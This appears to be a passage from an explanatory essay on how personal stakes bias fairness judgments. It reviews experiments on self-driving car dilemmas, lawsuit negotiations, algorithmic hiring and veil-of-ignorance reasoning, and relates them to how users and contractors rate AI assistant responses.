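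Some opponents of local data centers may be reacting to AI itself. In a randomized experiment for the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), University of Virginia researchers compared data centers with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. They concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge data centers by their view of the AI industry. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 Harvard survey whose designer concluded the opposite, that Americans judge data centers like other big industrial projects. Opinion changed so quickly between the two studies that both conclusions may have been right at the time. But worsening views of AI can't easily explain the whole change, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises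 sharply* reports that local opposition rose 12 points while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed about the same.

Many opponents would accept a data center on certain terms. Global Strategy Group found that voters opposed a local data center by 9 points but supported one by 31 points if it ran on clean energy instead of fossil fuels. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win them over. The median answer was $10,000, which suggests that many object to bearing costs without compensation. But 22 percent said they would need more than $1 million, so their objection is probably not about money, unless they were bargaining.

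### Which self-driving car people would buy

Experimenters can ask the same person about a rule in general and about living under it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan did this in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), using a decision that an AI might one day make. In the basic scenario, a self-driving car is about to hit several pedestrians and can save them only by swerving and killing its own passenger. The researchers ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total, whom they paid 25 cents each.

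| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger or kill ten pedestrians? | 76% chose sacrificing the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one person; approval rose to about the level in study 1 as the number grew |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member is riding with you? | Median 19 out of 100 for the sacrificing car, 50 for the protective car |
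| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among types of car by morality, by what others should have, and by what you would buy | Median for the sacrificing car: 50, 50 and 33 |
| 5 | 376 | Is the sacrifice moral, and should the law require it? | Median 70 out of 100 for morality; average support for a law was below 50 |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a self-driving car if the government required the sacrifice? | Median 21 out of 100 with the requirement, 59 without |

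In the first study, participants also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (always protect the passenger) to 100 (minimize deaths), and the median was 85. Their moral views mostly stayed the same when they imagined themselves in the car. They rated sacrificing the passengers as less moral when a family member was riding with them than when they were alone, but the average rating was still above the midpoint. They were much less willing to buy a car programmed to minimize deaths than to approve of one.

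Study 4 comes closest to a strict test because each participant judged the same cars from all three points of view. They gave the sacrificing car as many points as a car for other people as they did for its morality, but fewer as a car to buy themselves. The paper reports medians, so we can't tell how many individuals praised the car but rejected it for themselves, and the purchases were hypothetical.

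Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each person is tempted not to. The table below illustrates it with invented risks of death for two car owners. The first number in each cell is your risk, and the second is the risk of the other owner, who stands in for everyone else on the road.

| | Other car minimizes deaths | Other car protects its passenger |
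|---|---|---|
| **Your car minimizes deaths** | 1, 1 | 11, 0 |
| **Your car protects its passenger** | 0, 11 | 10, 10 |

Each emergency endangers ten pedestrians and one passenger, so if everyone spends time in both positions, the average person is ten times as likely to be one of the pedestrians as the passenger. For two car owners, a car that might sacrifice its passenger adds 1 to its owner's risk, while a car that protects its passenger adds 10 to the other owner's risk. Each owner can lower their own risk by 1 by buying a protective car, whatever the other buys. If both do so, each faces a risk of 10 instead of 1.

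A law requiring both cars to minimize deaths would solve this problem, and even a selfish owner should vote for it. Yet participants disliked such a law. In study 6, their support was below the midpoint even when they imagined that only they would die and ten pedestrians would live. Free-riding can therefore explain why they wouldn't buy the sacrificing car, but not why they opposed requiring everyone to have one. Perhaps they objected to a government deciding who should die. They may also have thought of themselves only as passengers, for whom the law would add risk without any benefit.

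Bonnefon and colleagues worry that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevents. Self-driving cars might prevent many ordinary accidents, and the law could slow their adoption by putting buyers off.

### Passenger or pedestrian

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik argue that the original result depended on having participants imagine themselves only as the passenger, though car owners are also pedestrians at times. In three experiments with 300 people each, some participants read that they were the passenger, and others that they could be the passenger or one of the ten pedestrians. In the first two experiments, other participants read the same scenarios about a stranger. Everyone then divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and one that would stay on course. The table shows how much more participants spent, on average,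 on the car that would swerve.

| Possible positions in the scenario | About "you" | About a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger only, first experiment | −£10,040 | +£10,640 |
| Passenger only, second experiment | −£5,973 | +£11,307 |
| Passenger or pedestrian, first experiment | +£30,027 | +£32,813 |
| Passenger or pedestrian, second experiment | +£28,360 | +£30,813 |

When the scenario mentioned only the passenger's position, participants favored the protective car for themselves and the sacrificing car for a stranger. This repeats Bonnefon's pattern with different people. Having themselves in the car changed how participants spent the money, but their moral ratings did not differ significantly between "you" and the stranger. When the scenario mentioned both positions, they strongly favored the sacrificing car for both themselves and the stranger.

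The third experiment shows that a personal stake can sometimes change the moral judgment too. On a ten-point scale of morality, participants rated the sacrificing car 1.11 points higher than the protective one when they were the only passenger. With a family member beside them, they rated it 1.20 points lower, even though the number of pedestrians had doubled to twenty. Mentioning the pedestrian's position removed most of this difference and made participants more willing to buy the sacrificing car and ride in it.

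Martin and colleagues conclude that giving people both perspectives removes the conflict between their morals and their purchases. They liken their wording to a veil of ignorance, in which people choose a rule before learning which position they will hold under it. But the wording also changes what participants are choosing. The scenario has only one car, so choosing the one that swerves protects participants if they turn out to be pedestrians. In real life, the car that endangers a pedestrian usually belongs to someone else, and buying a sacrificing car doesn't change how other people's cars behave, so the temptation in the payoff table remains. The experiments are better evidence that people would support a rule for all cars once they think about both positions than that they would buy a sacrificing car on their own.

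### When the user is the passenger

In the birthday quarrel, the user is like the passenger and her sister is like a pedestrian. An assistant that drafts the cold message gives the user what she wants that evening but harms her sister. Her sister may also have an assistant, though, and may ask it about the user. Each sister might like her own assistant to take her side while the other's urges patience, but both might still prefer two assistants that urge patience to two that draft cold messages.

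If people think this way, the judgment gap could depend on the question as well as on who answers it. A user who clicks thumbs-up is probably rating what she wanted for herself, while a contractor comparing answers for a stranger is closer to judging a rule for everyone. The two could disagree about the answer even if they would vote for the same rule. Researchers could check by asking both groups which answer assistants should give people in such quarrels, and which they would want in their own. They could test restrictions the same way, for example by asking people who want assistants to refuse certain medical questions whether they would accept a refusal when they were ill themselves.

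## How a personal stake shifts judgments of fairness

People who want a rule for everyone but themselves may know they are asking for special treatment. People can also make self-serving fairness judgments, in which their stake changes what they believe is fair, so they sincerely expect an impartial judge to take their side. In the birthday quarrel, the user may prefer the cold message because she thinks anyone who knew the facts would agree that her sister deserved it.

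*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an early demonstration by Messick and Sentis. Participants read that one person had earned $25 for seven hours of work, and said how much a second person should get for ten hours. The average answer was $35.24 when the participant was the one who had worked ten hours, and $30.29 when the other person was. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71. Participants stayed close to equal hourly pay when it favored them, and moved toward equal total pay when it didn't. Both principles are defensible, so it is easy to choose the one that benefits you without feeling selfish.

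### Two sides of one lawsuit

In 1993, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues used a real lawsuit from Texas to test whether a personal stake shifts judgments of fairness. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision that no one else saw. The driver admitted to drinking earlier that day, but the motorcyclist may have entered the intersection carelessly. The researchers randomly assigned 160 students to play the motorcyclist or the driver and gave them all the same case file. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a judge had awarded and named a settlement that would be fair "from the vantage point of a neutral third party".

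*Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) reports that, on average, students playing the motorcyclist guessed that the judge would award $14,527 more than students playing the driver did. The settlement they considered fair was also $17,709 higher, a gap of more than half the judge's actual award of $30,560.

The students might have been posturing before a negotiation, but they had little reason to misstate their guesses about the judge, since an accurate guess earned a bonus. The bonus was only a dollar, but Stark and Milyavsky cite a later experiment in which offering 100 euros didn't reduce the bias either. Instructions to be impartial may not help much. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes a study in which people investigated a cheating case for either a university or a student. Their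 assigned side biased their judgment even though the researchers had told them to be fair and objective.

The bias also cost both sides money. In a later run of the lawsuit experiment, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. The two sides' guesses of the judge's award differed by $6,562 on average in pairs that settled and by $41,800 in pairs that didn't. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reports the bias among real negotiators for teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

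A correlation between disagreement and failed negotiations doesn't show that the disagreement causes the failures, since stubborn people might both hold extreme views and refuse to settle. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) therefore varied when people learned their side. Some learned it before reading the case file, and others only after they had read the file, guessed the award and named a fair settlement. The reasoning, according to Autor's lecture slides *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), is that it should be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate afterward.

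The results supported this. Babcock and colleagues concluded that the bias itself causes negotiations to fail, and Autor notes that once the analysis accounted for how far apart a pair's views were, it no longer seemed to matter when they learned their sides. A stake therefore has much of its effect while people are reading. An AI's users are nearly always like the participants who knew their side before reading, because they have a side before they see the AI's answer.

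### What considering the other side changes

Warning people about the bias had no effect in the lawsuit experiments. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Babcock and colleagues had more success when they asked people to list the weaknesses in their own case. With the list, 4 percent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent without it.

Stark and Milyavsky repeated the exercise with 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for the two sides. They raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation, which made the judge's award $45,840. They then asked the students for a fair amount "irrespective of the judge's award".

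| Experiment | Gap in predicted award | Gap in fair settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $14,527 | $17,709 |
| Babcock and colleagues, no list | $21,783 | not reported |
| Babcock and colleagues, listed own weaknesses | $4,676 | not reported |
| Stark and Milyavsky, no list | $8,172 | $16,351 |
| Stark and Milyavsky, listed own weaknesses | −$3,065 | $15,684 |

Each gap is the motorcyclist's side minus the driver's. Listing weaknesses removed the gap in the law students' predictions (the small negative figure is not significantly different from zero) but barely changed the gap in what they thought was fair. They could see that a judge might disagree with them and still believe their client deserved more.

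The evidence that these fairness judgments were sincere is weaker than the evidence that the predictions were, because only accurate predictions could win a prize, and a student acting as a lawyer may have taken "fair" to mean fair to the client. Still, the clients were imaginary, so taking a side seems to be enough to shift people's judgments, as it was when people retold a story as the victim or the perpetrator.

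### Interest or ignorance

The lawsuit experiments compare two opposed sides, but the judgment gap is between affected people and detached raters. *The Moral High Ground* (Konow, 2008) included both groups, drawing on Adam Smith's idea of the impartial spectator, an informed judge with no stake in the outcome. Konow gave 1,383 students hypothetical decisions from six areas, including pollution, health care and welfare, and asked what *should* happen.

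In the pollution scenario, a regulator must decide how much a pulp mill has to reduce the waste it discharges into a river. Some students imagined living near the mill, some imagined working there and commuting from elsewhere, and some were spectators in another part of the country. Konow gave everyone the basic facts but varied what else they read. Some read how different levels of reduction would affect residents and workers, which Konow classed as relevant. Others read the demands of the homeowners' association and the labor union, which Konow classed as irrelevant, and some read both.

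Students with opposed stakes who had only the basic facts differed by an average of 14.6 points on a 100-point scale. Spectators' average fell between the two sides in all six scenarios, which was Konow's criterion for being unbiased. Adding relevant facts cut the gap between the two sides to 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding irrelevant information cut it only to 8.4 points, and students who got both kinds still differed by 8.9.

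For one of six scenarios, Konow adapted the case from the lawsuit experiments, where people read 27 pages and still disagreed. In Konow's version, the relevant facts lowered the figure given by the victim's side by about $36,000 and the figure given by the driver's side by about $15,000, narrowing the gap by some $20,000. The difference seems to be which facts people get, since a long file full of arguments for both sides gives each reader plenty to choose from.

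Students who knew the same few facts disagreed in the direction of their interests, so their stakes must have caused the difference. Relevant facts then reduced the effect of those stakes on their answers. A gap that closes when everyone gets the same information may therefore still have come from interest, not only from ignorance.

Impartial people can also lack relevant facts. Learning such facts moved spectators' average judgment by between 12 and 33 points, depending on the scenario. A spectator without them was unbiased in Konow's sense but could be far from the view of informed spectators. A contractor who doesn't know that the sister was in hospital is in a similar position. Konow counted facts as relevant only if they moved spectators, so these shifts don't show how often missing facts matter.

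Konow's definition treats a fact as irrelevant if it doesn't sway spectators, even if it matters a great deal to someone who lives by the river. The experiment therefore can't detect knowledge that outsiders fail to appreciate even when they hear it. Konow's students also only imagined having a stake, and the bias from a real one may be harder to overcome. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of practicing lawyers in which thinking about the weaknesses of their actual cases did not reduce their overconfidence.

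Practice at judging impartially doesn't seem to make people less biased when they later have a stake. Halko and Miettinen (2017), in *From ideals to deals*, had people divide 12 euros between a player who already had 6 euros and one who had none. Participants alternated between having a stake and arbitrating for others. Those who had already arbitrated proposed divisions further from the arbitrators' when they had a stake. Those who had a stake first showed no bias toward their old position when they became arbitrators. If this carries over to AI, a contractor who once had a quarrel like the one they are judging can still be impartial about it, but a contractor who uses an assistant at home may judge its answers there much as other users do.

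### Decisions by algorithms

Computer programs now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and which posts stay online. The people affected may learn little about the program beyond the outcome of their own case.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm to award its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more. Each worker read how the algorithm worked, saw its error rates for different groups, then submitted an ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers had chosen the results at random, which they explained at the end.

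The 579 workers in the analysis rated the process on six questions, which the researchers averaged into a score on a seven-point scale. The table shows how much each factor changed that score.

| Factor | Change in rated fairness |
|---|---|
| The worker failed instead of passing | −1.04 |
| Error rates differed between groups | −0.40 |
| The organization published details of the algorithm | −0.15 (not significant) |
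| Staff reviewed each decision | +0.09 (not significant) |
| The algorithm used machine learning instead of hand-written rules | +0.14 (not significant) |

On average, failing lowered ratings more than twice as much as bias against groups did, even though the bias was large. The biased version of the algorithm made errors about 10.7 percent of women and 2.6 percent of men, while in the other version both rates were close to 6.4 percent. But when an outside company had built the algorithm, bias lowered ratings by about a point, as much as failing did. When the organization's own staff had built it, bias made almost no difference. Whether people care more about their own result than about discrimination therefore depends on whom they can blame for the discrimination.

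All of these workers received a decision, so the study compares winners with losers and has no detached raters like Konow's spectators. Passing may have raised ratings, failing may have lowered them, or both. If a detached rater's score would fall halfway between the two groups' ratings, the judgment gap for each group would be only about half a point.

More recent studies also find a strong effect of the outcome. *AI Resource Allocation* reports an experiment with 929 people and four kinds of decision, in which a favorable outcome predicted fairness ratings better than the AI's transparency or the type of task did. The outcome was also the best predictor of trust and of willingness to use the AI. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, used the same process to allocate course topics to 329 people, but told some that an AI had decided and others that a lecturer had.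 People's perceptions depended on whether they liked the result, not on who they were told had decided, so the effect is not specific to AI.

The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a study in which Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler accepted or rejected nearly 250 people for a role those people wanted. The researchers concluded that employers who tell applicants an AI is unbiased won't be believed and may cause resentment.

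None of these experiments varied the algorithm's overall accuracy alongside the personal outcome, so they can't show which matters more. Researchers who want people's views on accuracy or procedure often ask participants who haven't received an outcome. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hiring systems with different error rates, explanations, appeals and audits, none of which had judged them. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants assessed a credit-rating AI without learning what rating they would get. This keeps the outcome from influencing people's judgments, but it also means they can't learn anything from it.

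### The rejected applicant

Suppose a hiring system rejects a woman and she calls the decision unfair. She may be biased, but she may also be the only person who can notice a mistake. She knows her old job involved the same work under a different title, while the employer sees only that the title doesn't match. Such mistakes are apparently common. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* cites a survey in which 88 percent of executives agreed that qualified candidates get screened out because their resumes don't match the job description exactly.

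Even a perfectly impartial applicant should lower her opinion of the system after an undeserved rejection. Imagine that a good system wrongly rejects 5 percent of qualified applicants and a bad one 30 percent, and that at first she thinks the two equally likely. If she knows that she is qualified, the probability that the system is bad, given that it rejected her, is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

An outsider learns much less from the same rejection. If the outsider assumes that only 30 percent of applicants are qualified and that both systems reject everyone else, a bad system rejects 79 percent of applicants and a good one 71.5 percent. A rejection then raises the outsider's estimate of the probability that the system is bad only from 50 to about 52 percent. In this invented example, two honest people can disagree sharply because one of them knows something about the case that the other doesn't.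 The applicant's advantage disappears if she is wrong about being qualified, and people often misjudge their own qualifications in their favor.

Some of the effect that Wang and colleagues found could therefore be reasonable inference, especially since one of their six questions asked whether the process would make mistakes. But failing also lowered ratings among the 153 workers who had expected to fail, and noticing an error explains their reaction less well. That explanation is still possible, since some may have expected to fail because they distrusted the algorithm.

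Researchers could separate the two explanations by having experts grade the applications without seeing the system's decisions, then asking every applicant how fair the system was. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Applicant | If people judge by interest alone | If people judge by the errors they notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, rejected | Unfair | Unfair |
| Unqualified, rejected | Unfair | Fair |
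| Qualified, accepted | Fair | Fair |
| Unqualified, accepted | Fair | Unfair |

We can't tell from the woman's complaint which explanation is right, since both predict it. People whom the system correctly rejected or mistakenly accepted provide better evidence. If correctly rejected applicants complain as much as wrongly rejected ones, their complaints tell us little about errors. But people who call the system unfair after getting a job they weren't qualified for are noticing errors even when admitting them is against their interest.

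The experts could make the same mistake as the system, such as treating an unfamiliar job title as a lack of experience. Researchers should also ask rejected applicants what went wrong, check their claims, and show the confirmed ones to detached raters. If the raters change their minds, they had been missing information. If they accept the facts but still think the rejection was fair, the applicants' stake is a more likely explanation for the disagreement, although applicants may also understand from experience why those facts matter.

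## Choosing rules without knowing one's own position

The rejected applicant's complaint is hard to interpret because the hiring system has already affected her. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people to choose a rule before they learn how it will affect them. If the user in the birthday quarrel and her sister had discussed AI assistants a year earlier, neither would have known which of them would later ask for help with an angry message and which would receive it. A bad rule could have hurt either of them, but neither could have chosen a rule to favor herself.

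A veiled stakeholder is someone whom a rule will affect in a way they can't yet foresee. A contractor who rates strangers' conversations is detached, meaning the rule won't affect them at all. Neither can gain by favoring one side, but they are impartial for different reasons and shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. Most experiments on the subject compare veiled people with people who know their position, and very few include anyone who is detached.

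### Rawls and Harsanyi

The philosopher John Rawls made the veil of ignorance famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people agreeing on the basic principles of their society from an "original position," in which they don't know their personal characteristics or what they value in life (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). They can't tell whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair, because nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage.

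Rawls also predicted that they would follow the maximin rule, which means comparing societies by their worst position and picking the one where that position is best. They don't know how likely they are to end up at the bottom and can't renegotiate if they do, so he expected them to protect themselves against that outcome.

The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. In Harsanyi's version, people assume that they have an equal chance of being anyone in the society, and choose whatever gives them the highest expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the person who gets it. With n people, the chance of being each one is 1/n, so

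expected utility = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is also the average utility of everyone in the society, so a selfish person behind Harsanyi's veil makes the same choice as a utilitarian who cares about everyone equally.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. For example, maximin requires choosing a rule that gives four people 6 each over one that gives one of them 5 and the other three 100 each. Harsanyi also objected that maximin would discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone lucky enough to have money, health or talent.

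In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls had already tried to separate two ideas that this criticism treats as one: maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a way of making decisions under uncertainty. He offered reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. If those reasons are good, a society could owe priority to its worst-off members even though maximin is a poor way of making decisions under uncertainty.

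Rawls and Harsanyi also disagreed about how much people behind the veil know. *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) calls Rawls's veil thick, because it hides any information people could use to estimate their chances, and Harsanyi's thin, because people know which positions exist and treat them as equally likely. But even a thick veil doesn't require maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four standard rules for choosing without probabilities. One is maximin, and another is to treat every possibility as equally likely, which is Harsanyi's assumption.

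### Four equally likely positions

A small example shows where these approaches differ. Four people must adopt either rule M or rule P before chance assigns each of them a position. The numbers are the payoffs for each position.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule M | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| Rule P | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 7.75 |

If people knew their positions and voted selfishly, those in positions 1 and 2 would choose P, those in positions 3 and 4 would choose M, and the vote would be tied. When they don't know their positions, they all have the same one-in-four chance of each payoff.

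Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses M, and someone who follows maximin chooses P, because P's lowest payoff is 6 and M's is 2. Most people fall in between, because an extra 4 matters more to someone who has 2 than to someone who has 14. Economists represent this with a utility function that rises more slowly as the payoff grows. Common choices are the square root of the payoff and its logarithm. The logarithm flattens out faster, so it describes a more cautious person.

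| Basis for choosing | Rule M | Rule P | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 9 | 7.75 | M |
| Lowest payoff (maximin) | 2 | 6 | P |
| Average square root | 2.780 | 2.771 | M, narrowly |
| Average natural logarithm | 1.864 | 2.030 | P |
| Largest possible regret (lower is better) | 4 | 8 | M |

The last row uses minimax regret, another of the four standard rules. A person's regret is how much more the other rule would have paid in the same position. Someone who chose M and landed in position 1 would have a regret of 4, while someone who chose P and landed in position 4 would have a regret of 8.

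With logarithmic utility, Harsanyi's method gives the same answer as Rawls's. An experimenter who watches a person choose P therefore can't tell whether that person gives absolute priority to the worst-off or is cautious about money. *Biases in choices about fairness* explains that these motives are hard to separate because a choice about inequality behind the veil is also a choice about risk. There, "2 percent of people live in poverty" means the same as "you have a 2 percent chance of living in poverty".

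A contractor choosing between M and P for four strangers faces no such gamble. Even a reckless contractor has nothing of their own at stake and can only decide how much one stranger's gain should count against another's loss.

### Early experiments and a compromise rule

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports that laboratory studies of the veil have mostly found that it makes people give more priority to the worst-off. In the best-known exception, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups discuss principles for distributing income and agree on one before the members learned what they would earn. The groups tended to guarantee everyone a minimum and maximize income above it, rather than choose maximin or the highest average.

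An experiment that offers only two rules can make people look more divided than they are. In the example, a third rule could pay 5, 6, 10 and 14, with an average of 8.75 and a lowest payoff only 1 less than P's. A group that required a minimum payoff of 5 and then wanted the highest average would choose this rule over both M and P. So would a person with square-root utility and a person with logarithmic utility, even though they disagreed when M and P were the only options.

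### The veil as an exercise before judging

Other researchers have asked people to reason behind the veil before making an ordinary moral judgment, including Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, which reports seven experiments with 6,261 people. In one version of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a sixth off a footbridge. Some participants first imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the six, and said what they would want for themselves. Pushing would give them a five-in-six chance of surviving, and not pushing a one-in-six chance. These participants then judged the original dilemma, and were more likely to approve of pushing than people who had not done the exercise.

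Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) describes an experiment on whether a real $200 donation should go to an American or an Indian charity that treats blindness. Participants who first imagined having a one-in-three chance of being an American who benefited, and a two-in-three chance of being an Indian who did, were more likely to give the money to the Indian charity.

The exercise might affect people's judgments simply by getting them to think about probabilities. To check this, the researchers used a case in which a self-driving car could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined having an equal chance of being each of the ten people, while a comparison group imagined having a nine-in-ten chance of being the passenger. The first group was still more willing to approve of saving the nine.

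The people who skipped the veil-of-ignorance exercise had no stake in the trolley or the donation, so they were already judging as outsiders. The exercise still changed what outsiders approved of, so it must do more than remove self-interest. Perhaps it makes people consider the dilemma from each victim's point of view.

Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making*, argue that a veil should give people even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, so that neither self-interest nor attitudes to risk can determine their answer. If a car must choose between one passenger and nine pedestrians, even a purely selfish person with a nine-in-ten chance of being a pedestrian would want it to save the pedestrians. Even odds would remove that motive, because the person would have a 50 percent chance of surviving whatever the car did. But they also make being the one passenger as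 likely as being in the group of nine pedestrians. Harsanyi's veil gives a person an equal chance of being each of the ten people, and it is meant to let self-interest favor the larger group.

### Who should get the last ventilator

During the first U.S. peak of COVID-19, the same three researchers and two colleagues tried the exercise on a decision hospitals feared they would face. A doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first, and a 25-year-old arrived moments later. Whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80, so the choice is between saving 15 years of life and saving 55.

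In the first study, 66 percent of people who did the exercise judged it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53 percent of those who didn't. In a larger repeat with 1,256 people, the figures were 61 and 53 percent. The effect was modest, and in the first study it was not statistically significant when participants answered on a scale instead of yes or no. More people failed the comprehension check in the exercise group than in the comparison group, but including them barely changed the results.

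The effect was much larger among participants aged 60 and over, of whom 33 percent approved without the exercise and 62 percent with it. Age made a significant difference only among participants who had not done the exercise. The researchers concluded that the exercise had removed a self-serving bias. That is plausible, but only 37 older participants in the analysis had done the exercise, and none of them was waiting for a ventilator. Older people may also give more weight to a patient's place in line for reasons unrelated to their own chances. Some may have approved to be consistent, since they had just said they would want the younger patient saved.

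### Thick and thin veils on the road

Bruno and colleagues tested whether Rawls's and Harsanyi's veils of ignorance lead people to different choices. They told 239 Italians that a self-driving car with one passenger was about to crash into three pedestrians, and that they might be the passenger or one of the pedestrians. Participants chose among three maneuvers, described only by each person's chance of survival.

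| Maneuver | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| Save the most people | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Protect the worst-off (maximin) | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

Behind the thick veil, participants saw these chances without labels identifying each person. Behind the thin veil, they saw the labels but did not know which person they would be. Finally, they learned their own role. Bruno and colleagues expected more people to choose maximin behind the thick veil and more to maximize the number of survivors behind the thin one.

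| What participants knew | Protect the passenger | Save the most people | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, thick veil | 4% | 64% | 33% |
| First study, thin veil | 6% | 52% | 42% |
| First study, "you are the passenger" | 28% | 28% | 44% |
| First study, "you are a pedestrian" | 5% | 72% | 23% |
| Second study, thick veil | 3% | 46% | 51% |
| Second study, thin veil | 5% | 38% | 57% |

Bruno and colleagues' first study found the opposite of what they expected. But all the participants had seen the scenarios in the same order, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 76 people and varied the order. The difference between the two veils was no longer significant. Whether people look at the problem as Rawls or Harsanyi described it may matter less than philosophers have supposed, at least in a brief online questionnaire.

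The effect of lifting the veil was more consistent across the studies. In the first study, 72 percent of people who learned they were a pedestrian chose to save the most people, compared with 28 percent of those who learned they were the passenger. The second study found a similar gap between pedestrians who would be saved by that choice and those who would be killed by it.

Caution can't easily explain the maximin choices behind the thick veil. A person who might receive 2 or 18 dollars can reasonably prefer a safer sum in between, but there is no outcome between living and dying. Someone with an equal chance of being each of the four people has a 74.5 percent chance of surviving if the car saves the most people and 52 percent if it follows maximin. A third of participants in the first study and half of those in the second still chose maximin. Unless they misread the numbers, they were giving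 up some of their own chance of survival so that nobody would face almost certain death.

People behind a veil can therefore keep different ideas of fairness, and the veil may even widen those differences. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment by Michael Kurschilgen in which some participants stated their moral views behind a veil before making a decision. They behaved less selfishly than the others, but their fairness judgments were more polarized. Rawls hoped the veil would lead people to agree on one set of principles, but in this experiment it seems to have led them to disagree over ideals instead of interests.

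### Choosing a rule for an AI that harvests trees

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford ran five online studies in which 2,508 people chose a rule for an AI and then experienced the result. None of the scenarios so far let people do this.

Each participant joined a group of four harvesters, each with their own field, and an AI that could help some of them. The fields ranged from sparse to dense, and participants earned a larger bonus when more trees came from their field. The researchers told each participant that they had been picked at random to choose the AI's rule, and that the rest of the group would never find out who had chosen. They could choose rule M, under which the AI would collect as many trees as possible by helping the people with dense fields, or rule P, under which it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players.

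The researchers randomly assigned participants to learn their field before or after choosing, then compared the two groups' choices using an odds ratio. If half the people who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72 percent of those who didn't know theirs did so, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean that 90 percent did.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
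|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with written rules and bar charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the harvest as a video game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labeled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | Not significant |

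Studies 2 and 3 are the best guide to the size of the effect because they were the largest and were preregistered. The estimate from study 1 is so imprecise that the true odds ratio could plausibly be as low as 3. Still, the veil made people more likely to help the worst-off in four of the five studies, including the one in which participants spent a minute moving a figure around the screen and cutting down trees instead of looking at a chart.

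In study 5, participants still saw bar charts of what each rule would do, but no description in words. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need a principle in words before the veil can prompt moral reasoning. If so, the phrase "most disadvantaged" may partly explain the results of the other studies, since it hints at a moral reason to choose the rule it describes. But study 5 was small, with 196 people in the analysis, so it could have missed an effect as modest as the one in study 2.

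### Keeping the rule once it costs something

Rawls thought people would still endorse what they had chosen behind the veil after it was lifted. To test this, Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a new field after the harvest and asked which rule they would choose for another round. They were most interested in participants whose chosen rule had helped them the first time but would not help them in the new field.

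Among such people in study 2, those who had first chosen to help the worst-off now had a dense field and would do better by switching. Of those who had chosen behind the veil, 66 percent kept their rule, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their field. Among people who had first chosen to collect the most trees and now had a sparse field, 29 percent of the veiled group and 33 percent of the others kept their rule.

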